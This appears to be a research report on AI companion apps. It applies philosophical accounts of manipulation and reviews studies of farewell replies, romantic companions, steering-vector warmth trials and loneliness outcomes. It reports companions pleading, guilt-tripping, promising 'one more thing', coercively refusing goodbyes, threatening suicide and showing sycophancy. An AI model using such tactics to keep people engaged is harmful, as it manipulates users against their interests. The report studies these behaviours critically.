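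Nagging is the obvious counterexample. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times doesn't mislead his parents about anything, and their irritation is appropriate. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader "Mistake Account" to include such cases. It counts weakness of will as a mistake, so it covers parents who give in against their better judgement. But some parents may sensibly decide that it's worth giving their son a phone to stop the nagging. They haven't made a mistake, yet he has still nagged them into it.

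The pressure account fits nagging much better. It places manipulation between persuasion and coercion, where refusing is unpleasant but a reasonable person could still do it. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and the patient takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Most defenders of this account say only that pressure is one way to manipulate. It is hard to claim more, because Iago manipulates Othello without pressure when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife.

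Klenk's own account is about the manipulator's attitude. In his 2020s work he calls that attitude first carelessness and later indifference, and it has two parts:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
- The manipulator disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons they have for it.

A person may well have good reasons to do what a manipulator wants. Even if a car suits its buyer perfectly, a salesman who appeals to the buyer's pride only because that sells cars has manipulated him. By Klenk's definition, parents of young children are manipulators too, since they often use whatever method works because the child can't yet grasp the reasons. Klenk accepts this awkward result and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. His account can therefore identify manipulation without showing that anyone has done wrong.

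Other philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. Used this way, the five accounts describe different complaints a user might have about a companion app.

### The accounts applied to five bonding features

Suppose an adult uses a companion app and knows it is a program. It has a warm tone and remembers her troubles. It says "I missed you" when she returns, tells her within a week that it loves her, and pleads with her when she leaves. The company chose all five features because tests showed they kept people using the app, and has not told her this. The verdicts below are this report's, reached by applying the philosophers' accounts to this case.

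| Feature | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Only if she could not easily learn its purpose | Loose reading only | Only if it makes her think someone cares | No | Yes |
| Memory of her troubles | Only if the app secretly times its reminders | Loose reading, in part | Only if it makes her think someone cares | Only if it makes leaving harder | Yes |
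| "I missed you" | Partly, since she sees the words but not their purpose | Loose reading only | Yes, if she takes it as true | A little | Yes |
| Early declarations of love | Partly, for the same reason | Loose reading only | Yes, if she takes them as sincere | Some, since they call for an answer | Yes |
| Pleading when she leaves | No, unless its purpose counts | Loose reading only | Yes, if it causes unwarranted guilt | Yes | Yes |

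Pleading is the easiest feature to condemn. It makes leaving unpleasant, and any guilt it causes is probably unwarranted because the program probably feels nothing. Pleading is hard to condemn only under Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence account, because users can easily see it. This is a weakness in the account, not a defence of pleading. Supporters of the account might reply that the company hides why the companion pleads, but this would make the account much broader, because sellers rarely explain why they chose their words.

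A warm tone is the easiest feature to defend, and most of the accounts give little reason to object to it. It counts as manipulation on Klenk's indifference account only because of how this company chose it. Another company might use the same tone because distressed people find it easier to take in advice from someone kind. That company would care whether the tone helped users recognise good reasons, so Klenk's definition would not apply.

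Memory is harder to judge because it depends on how the app uses it. A user has good reason to value a companion that remembers her mother is ill and takes this into account when she asks about holidays. But if it mentions the illness just as she starts to lose interest in the app, it is using her worry to keep her. Even an accurate memory can mislead. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel that it genuinely cared. This would be a reasonable inference about a person, because people tend to remember what matters to them, but the software stores such details automatically.

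Whether an app manipulates a user by saying "I missed you" or "I love you" depends partly on how she understands the words. If she treats them as lines in a story, they needn't give her a false belief. They may still influence her in ways she can't see, for example if the app sends "I missed you" whenever she uses it less. An early "I love you" also puts some pressure on her, since it is awkward to leave unanswered.

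A company could pass any one of these tests while failing the others. It could explain all its methods openly and still have its companion plead with users who try to leave, which would fail at least one test. Or it could avoid lies and pleading but choose every friendly phrase by how long it kept people online.

### Companions that answer a goodbye

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that steers users against their own interests. In one common type, the button for declining a discount says something like "No, I like paying full price". A companion app can do this in conversation, most obviously when the user says goodbye.

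*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examines whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. The paper then examines how six companion apps replied to a goodbye, using 200 replies from each.

The 1,200 farewells came from simulated users, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells". The language model GPT-4o wrote four casual messages to each companion, and the researchers then added a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They sorted the companions' manipulative replies into six tactics.

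Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used any. Including it lowers the overall share to about 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with US adults. The final samples total 3,458 people, although the summary gives 3,300. In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. They then sent a scripted goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

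The table combines three sets of results. The shares come from the app audit and add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. The messages and seconds are averages from the experiment with Jessie. The last column comes from a later experiment in which people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale out of 100.

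| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages after goodbye | Seconds after goodbye | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
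| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral reply | A simple goodbye | None | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, producing the headline finding of up to 14 times more engagement. That multiple is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after the neutral reply. They stayed for about 90 seconds after the promise, compared with about 15 seconds after the neutral reply.

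Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". Anger was linked to extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not to extra time, so some people may have stayed just long enough to object. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the effects. These findings rest on ratings given after the conversation ended, so they are less certain than the finding that the replies kept people in the conversation.

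The researchers also read 250 conversations that people had continued after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. After the companion wrote that it was grabbing one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another participant was less polite and told the companion, Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol".

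A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested "one more thing" after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations. It worked equally well after both. Curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than after a neutral reply, while enjoyment was about the same.

The third experiment, with 1,137 people, showed that the most effective tactic was also one of the least risky for the company. People who read pleading or controlling replies were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. "One more thing" did no worse than a neutral reply on either measure, though people rated it as more manipulative.

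This is a problem for the pressure account, because "one more thing" attaches no penalty to leaving. The line is trickery if the companion has nothing worth hearing, and it is manipulation on Klenk's account if the company cares only that it works. There is some support for the hidden-influence account too. According to a 2026 summary of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they perceived a manipulative intent, so the tactic seems to work best on people who don't recognise it.

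The experiments show that these replies can prolong a conversation, but they didn't measure whether the replies create a bond. Participants were paid and had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes. Guilt might matter far more to someone who has talked to the same companion for two years. De Freitas's prediction that displays of distress have a stronger effect on users who are more attached therefore still needs to be tested.

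The audit has a different weakness. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Some characters on such apps are meant to be jealous or domineering, and their fans may enjoy being told that they can't leave. The coding didn't separate these replies from ones that users would find unwelcome.

### Romantic companions that resist being left

Chen and Hiniker's September 2026 study offers evidence about longer relationships. The participants came from seven countries and were 18 to 25 when their AI relationships began. The relationships had lasted between one month and two years, and ten of the 16 were ongoing. The interviews averaged 66 minutes, and most participants then added screenshots of their chats to an online board with prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. The researchers looked for common themes in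 this material without starting from a fixed list.

The participants had used companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, but also ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Some of their companions moved quickly toward romance. One wrote an essay on a topic it had been discussing with its user and ended by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Another took its user to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed.

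Some companions also asked for reassurance. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another companion sent a woman phone notifications while she was visiting her human boyfriend, asking why she was with a person and not with it.

Leaving could be difficult even when the companion stayed friendly. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt her decision. When she logged in several years later to find material for the study, it told her, "I've missed you." In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide.

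One participant described how her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to continue. A quarrel like this puts pressure on the user even if nobody planned it to sell messages.

Chen and Hiniker call these designs "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests and not their own. The term is useful because it covers designs that the farewell study could not, such as manufactured quarrels and early declarations of love. But anyone who uses it is also making a claim about what the design does for the company, which interviews with users can't establish.

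The participants chose which parts of their chats to share, and some of these were more benign. When the Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, but added that she would always have it until then.

### Whether software can manipulate, or only its maker

If an AI companion begs its user to stay, it isn't obvious that anyone has manipulated her. On Noggle's account of manipulation, as Werner (2024) describes it in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, an agent must intentionally influence someone's attitudes. A language model may have no intentions, and its developers may never have instructed it to beg. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative goodbyes came from developers' instructions or emerged in training, or whether the designers knew about them.

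People can manipulate without consciously planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which seems to be the point, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want a certain result and be reckless about how they get it. Many companies that train a chatbot to keep users engaged would meet that description.

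The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tests different designs and keeps the ones that increase use. The algorithm might settle on a design that would clearly be manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could insist that this isn't manipulation because nobody intended it, or call it manipulation in a looser sense. Nyholm prefers the term "manipulation-like" influence.

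Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that a website's design can have a function even if nobody intended its effects, and that on Klenk's indifference view this is enough to make it potentially manipulative. If pleading remains in an AI companion because it keeps users online, then that is its function. This matters more as the process becomes automatic. Klenk (2025) argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that generative AI makes effective manipulation possible at scale. A company can now generate thousands of different pleas without writing any itself.

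*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can attribute an intention to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, or its foreseeable effects. It cites Replika's promise that users can "form an actual emotional connection" with the app. It accepts that attributing intention becomes harder when a system acts independently of its designers.

A user deciding whether to trust an app needs to know how it behaves, and whether the software has intentions makes little difference to her. Intentions matter more for blame, but the company can rarely escape blame by pointing to the software. It chose what to train the chatbot for, and it could test how the chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. Not checking was careless. If the company found that the chatbot pleaded with users to stay, and kept the pleading because users stayed longer, then the company engineered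 any resulting bond, regardless of whether a person or the software first produced the words.

A user who writes a possessive character for their own amusement hasn't manipulated the stranger who later talks to it. The company that offers the character to strangers has more responsibility, because it can decide what the character may say when someone tries to leave.

### Courtship, advertising and fiction

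A company could object that this reasoning would also condemn lovers, advertisers and novelists, who influence people's feelings without anyone expecting them to rely on rational argument. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that pursuing romantic love often involves, and may even require, behaviour that deserves to be called manipulation. She thinks an autonomous person would not necessarily want to be spared it.

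Baron thinks there is a presumption against manipulation, but that circumstances can remove it altogether, as they do for a trick play in sport or a sad scene in a drama. In other cases the wrong remains but another need outweighs it, such as finding a terrorist's bomb. A company therefore has to show that its AI companion resembles the harmless cases, not just that such cases exist.

Courtship is the closest comparison for an AI companion's early declarations of love. A suitor who exaggerates his indifference or carefully plans a perfect evening is trying to influence someone's feelings, but he is also risking his own. She can do the same to him, and if things go well, they will soon find out what the other is like. The company behind the companion takes no such risk, and it can test a line on many users before choosing which version to keep. Courtship also has limits. Few people would excuse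 a man for telling his girlfriend he will kill himself if she leaves, even if he said it out of love.

Advertising has prompted a similar debate. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to people possessed by demons that made them want silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Robert Arrington replied that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that its critics greatly overestimate its power. Similar caution is reasonable with AI products, because keeping people in a conversation for another minute takes far less influence than making them fall in love.

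Advertisements are usually recognizable as advertisements, but when a companion says it has one more thing to tell the user, the appeal to stay comes from the character she confides in. Knowing about the commercial motive might not protect her. Klenk describes a marketing expert called Zaire who starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

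The best defence of a companion that pleads is that it is playing a character in a fiction. People go to tragedies to be upset, and someone who chooses a jealous vampire as a companion can expect some jealousy. How much this excuses depends on what the user agreed to, and on whether agreement can remove the wrong at all. But the defence also assumes that the user can step outside the story. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion to stop making sexual remarks while they were pretending to have dinner, and it apologised but then started again.

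A goodbye also usually comes from outside the story. A user who says she is logging off is probably talking about her actual evening, and she may have a train to catch or a child to put to bed. A companion that begs her to stay is using a fictional need to change a real decision.

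## Attachment, dependence and the evidence on users' wellbeing

An AI companion that pleads with a user to stay at the end of a conversation may keep her there for another minute, and its maker may have wronged her. Whether having the companion leaves her worse off is a separate question that depends on how her life goes over the following weeks and months. Researchers have only recently begun to measure these longer-term effects.

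### When attachment becomes dependence

Symptoms of dependence also appear in ordinary marriages. A woman attached to her husband seeks him out, turns to him when she is upset and suffers when he is away for long. Nobody calls this a disorder, so the same behaviour toward a chatbot does not by itself show harm. De Freitas makes strong claims about how attached users become, but says attachment can be beneficial. He would let designers keep constant availability and empathic replies, and would remove features that destabilise the bond or exploit the user's urge to care for the character.

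Strong feelings for an AI companion can also be a misleading sign of how much a user benefits from it. When an attachment figure responds unreliably, people may become anxious about the relationship and seek reassurance more intensely. A user who checks on her companion forty times a day may be insecure about the relationship, and may benefit less from it than someone who talks to hers once a week.

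Attachment becomes emotional dependence when it harms the user or displaces better support. Suppose a widower talks to his AI companion every night and would grieve if it vanished, but still goes to choir practice on Thursdays. He is attached, but nothing so far suggests that he is dependent. A student who keeps cancelling on her friends to stay in with her companion is probably dependent. A housebound woman with nobody to call may rely on her companion more than either of them, but if it does her no harm and displaces nothing better, she isn't dependent in this sense. The psychologist Rose Guingrich makes a similar point about heavy users in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025), where she asks what alternatives they have and how accessible those are.

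Research on addiction suggests one way to spot trouble early. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, which means enjoying it, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, since people return to cafés they enjoy. But people can also keep wanting something they no longer like, as when a gambler keeps playing a machine that stopped being fun years ago. A love drug that proved addictive, as Savulescu and Sandberg feared one might, could leave a couple in the same position.

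If someone wants a thing more and more but likes it less, that is a warning sign of dependence, but it isn't proof. Many couples grow more attached as their early excitement fades, and it does them no harm. Liking doesn't prove that a user is doing well either, because someone may enjoy her time with an AI companion while her friendships lapse. To identify dependence, researchers therefore have to measure liking, wanting and what happens to the rest of the person's life.

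### Setting the strength of relationship-seeking

The most informative study so far is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). It reports two randomised trials, with 3,534 British adults in total, that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

They did this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction:

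new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength. At 0 the model behaves as usual, a positive value makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative value makes it colder and more formal.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, using features such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or interest in the user, while the other avoided these features. They trained the vector so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the other replies more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers, and used five strengths in the trials (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1).

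The trials used steering to make the model warm or cold. Written instructions would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden them during the conversation. In a simulation, users asked models to change their style halfway through a conversation. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even at steering strengths beyond those used in the trials.

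The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Some of the effects attributed to "relationship-seeking" may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the five strengths, to emotional topics or debates about government policy, and to a version with or without memory of earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparing a month's use with a single session gives weaker evidence.

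### Four weeks with a warmer AI

The table compares people in the four-week trial who talked with relationship-seeking versions (0.5 and 1) to those who talked with relationship-avoiding versions (−0.5 and −1). Most differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100, but the two health measures are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
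|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
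| Positive mood just after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking models, and the rest came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones.

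Separation distress, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose in every group, and faster with relationship-seeking AI. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that grows while liking declines. They acknowledge that excitement also fades in good human relationships, but note that people in those relationships usually gain something deeper. In the trial, participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was steeper with the warmer models.

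This is a reasonable interpretation, but separation distress is an imperfect measure of wanting. It is also an ordinary sign of attachment, and someone can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. That could show that they had become attached, or just that people feel sadder about an ending when it is near.

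The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behaviour. After the final session, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, yet 44% chose it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had interacted with the AI only once. But participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models overall, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness.

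Attachment and engagement were highest when warmth was set to a strength of 0.5, and lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants readily noticed it. Even people whose AI had no memory rated the relationship-seeking versions as more personalised, by 13 points. Over a month, at least, a warm manner seems to have produced much of the effect that companies expect from memory.

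The researchers looked for dependence in individuals by classifying whether each person's liking and wanting of the AI had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%, while 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that for every 23 people who use relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI, one more will show this pattern. The estimate is one in 11 when the relationship-seeking AI discusses emotional topics and the relationship-avoiding AI discusses politics.

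The 23% may include people whose liking fell only slightly, because the classification depends on the direction of each change, regardless of its size. It also does not require any harm or loss of other support. Most of these people may have been only mildly attached to an AI they had begun to find boring.

The health results are more reassuring than talk of dependency suggests. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. Relationship-seeking AI produced no discernible benefit. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to make an average benefit or harm of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely.

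The topic of conversation mattered slightly. People who discussed their feelings for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. But they were no worse off than people who had used the AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that emotional conversations displaced something more useful rather than doing direct damage. That explanation rests partly on a comparison between two trials, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

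### Where the commercial incentive points

Kirk and colleagues also used another AI model to rate 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking they were. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model behaved like the trial's model set to a strength of about 0.28.

The typical assistant of 2025 was below 0.5, the level of warmth at which engagement and attachment were both highest. A company with such an assistant would therefore have had reason to make it warmer if it wanted to increase engagement. This is an inference from the trial, which did not observe any company's decisions. If it is right, users would have become more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship, with no measurable gain in their wellbeing. A company that foresaw this and still made its assistant warmer because attached customers return would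 have engineered the bond.

Training assistants on people's preferences could unintentionally have the same result, because developers often collect those preferences in single conversations. Relationship-seeking AI had an 11-point advantage in the first session, nearly three times its advantage a month later. So training on first impressions rewards warmth more than users' later opinions would justify.

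The trial tested strengths of 0 and 0.5 but nothing in between, so the true peak could be somewhat lower or higher. Participants were also paid to talk, so their ratings may not show whether people would subscribe. Because engagement fell at the highest strength, a company guided by engagement would eventually have reason to stop increasing the strength. This may not hold back companion apps much, since people who seek an AI girlfriend might prefer much more warmth than the general public does.

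### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of benefit. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes either talking with an AI companion, talking with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 34 to 27 on a 100-point scale among those who talked with the AI, and from 38 to 31 among those who talked with a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The researchers excluded about half of the participants, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they included them.

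A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether talking to any chatbot would reduce loneliness. Loneliness fell by 9 points after a conversation with a caring companion, by 2 after one with a formal assistant, and not at all after one with a chatbot that could only do tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. All three used the same underlying model, so the caring manner seems to have mattered. The researchers asked another group about loneliness only afterwards, so the question could not tell people beforehand what the study was about. In that group, people who had talked with the companion were still 11 points less lonely than those who had talked with the limited chatbot.

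In a separate experiment, the same researchers had people talk with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Participants were less lonely after each day's conversation than before it, by about 6 points on average. But loneliness also declined over the week in a comparison group that only filled in a daily survey. In a later review, De Freitas says the benefits did not build up from one session to the next and describes the relief as acute rather than durable.

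Temporary relief is still valuable because someone who feels less lonely each evening has better evenings, even if the loneliness returns. Loneliness normally prompts people to look for company, so it would be more worrying if the relief removed that motivation. The evidence on this is slight, but one trial discussed below found that people with an AI companion temporarily wanted company more.

A few users report much larger benefits. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. Nobody can check what would have happened without it, but a policy that abruptly removed such companions would carry a serious risk.

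### Trials lasting several weeks

In the longer trials, the benefits mostly disappear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks chatting with Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or perceived effects on their relationships. The Replika users wanted support and company more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three.

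Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger and more positive effects on their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health changed no more than other participants' scores. The questionnaire may have missed a real effect. Or perhaps people who come to see a chatbot as a companion also come to believe that it is doing them good, in which case users' own reports are a poor guide to its effects.

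In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial of 981 people. They varied whether participants used text or one of two voices and whether their conversations were personal. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, and this finding has attracted more attention than the main result. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so the correlation may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

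A 2026 trial compared a chatbot with a human texting partner, which is the most demanding comparison. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-term university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with "Sam", an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, but was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

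Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, though the trial did not test this explanation. If Li is right, a companion that appears to need care might relieve loneliness better than Sam, which would be an argument against banning displays of need altogether.

De Freitas fairly objects that the students who texted each other had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other friends, which a chatbot on a phone can't easily do. This is a real advantage of people, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the texting. Li describes the trial as initial evidence in her thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive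 chatbot* (2025).

### Studies of people who already use companions

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI themselves, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used their companions intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and came to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. The most engaged users also spent less time with other people in person, and this reduced contact statistically accounted for most of the association.

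This is consistent with companions displacing human company, but doesn't establish that they do. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and wellbeing. A man whose friends moved away that year might have turned to Character.AI because he was alone. The associations were also small. Heavier use at the start was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey. Heavy users were less likely to return than light users, so the researchers corrected for this statistically.

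Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, were better able to test whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, because they followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. They surveyed participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The study was exploratory and cannot establish which of these patterns is correct.

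The findings on lonely users also conflict. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions have lower wellbeing. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest. Having a small social network is not the same as being lonely, so the two studies may describe different people. The same companion might also comfort a user who has nobody else but keep another from calling a friend.

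### Why the results differ

The table compares the main studies. For the one-week and three-week trials, it counts only people who finished.

| Study | Participants | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 296 adults | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Less lonely straight afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | 676 adults | 1 week | Daily survey | Less lonely after each session, with no build-up |
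| UBC | 296 students | 2 weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other ways of using a chatbot | No significant effect of assigned conditions |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the AI | More attachment, no discernible health benefit |
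| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users | About 1 year | None assigned | Sustained use went with lower wellbeing |
| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults | 1 year | None assigned | Depended on the measure of loneliness |

Differences in when researchers asked their questions explain much of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt within minutes of a conversation. The longer trials mostly used questionnaires about people's lives in general, which a short, pleasant conversation is unlikely to change. In both the UBC trial and that of Kirk and colleagues, chatbots improved people's mood in the short term without improving these broader scores. A companion can therefore make someone feel better after a conversation without making them any less lonely a month later.

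The comparison group matters almost as much. An AI companion does well compared with sitting alone for 15 minutes but badly compared with texting a new acquaintance. Both comparisons are fair, but the first is more relevant to a user who has no acquaintance to text. The two four-week trials had no group without AI, so when Kirk and colleagues report no benefit to health, they mean that warm AI was no better than cold AI. Their trials cannot rule out that both did people some good, or some harm.

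The participants differed too. First-year students are surrounded by people in the same position, and Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC study's senior author, thinks companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as the elderly. Studies of older people have not yet settled this. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that among 291 older adults living alone, frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to use it. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants and found no significant reduction in loneliness, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a very large benefit or a very large harm.

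The trials also differ in how small an effect they could detect. With 155 people, Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed a modest improvement or decline. Any average effect that Kirk and colleagues missed must have been small, but an average can hide opposite effects. If a companion slightly helped nineteen people and badly harmed the twentieth, the average might be close to zero. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that researchers have documented dependency-like use and displacement of other relationships in some groups of users, but have not measured how often companions cause them in the population as a whole.

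### Years of use, adolescents and people who chose the product

None of the randomised trials lasted more than four weeks, and the observational studies stop at about a year. Chen and Hiniker interviewed people whose AI relationships had lasted up to two years, and some Replika users must have had theirs for much longer. A month is long enough for the novelty to wear off, but probably not for a neglected friendship to end or for someone to give up looking for a partner. It may also be too short for some benefits to appear, such as a shy person slowly gaining confidence.

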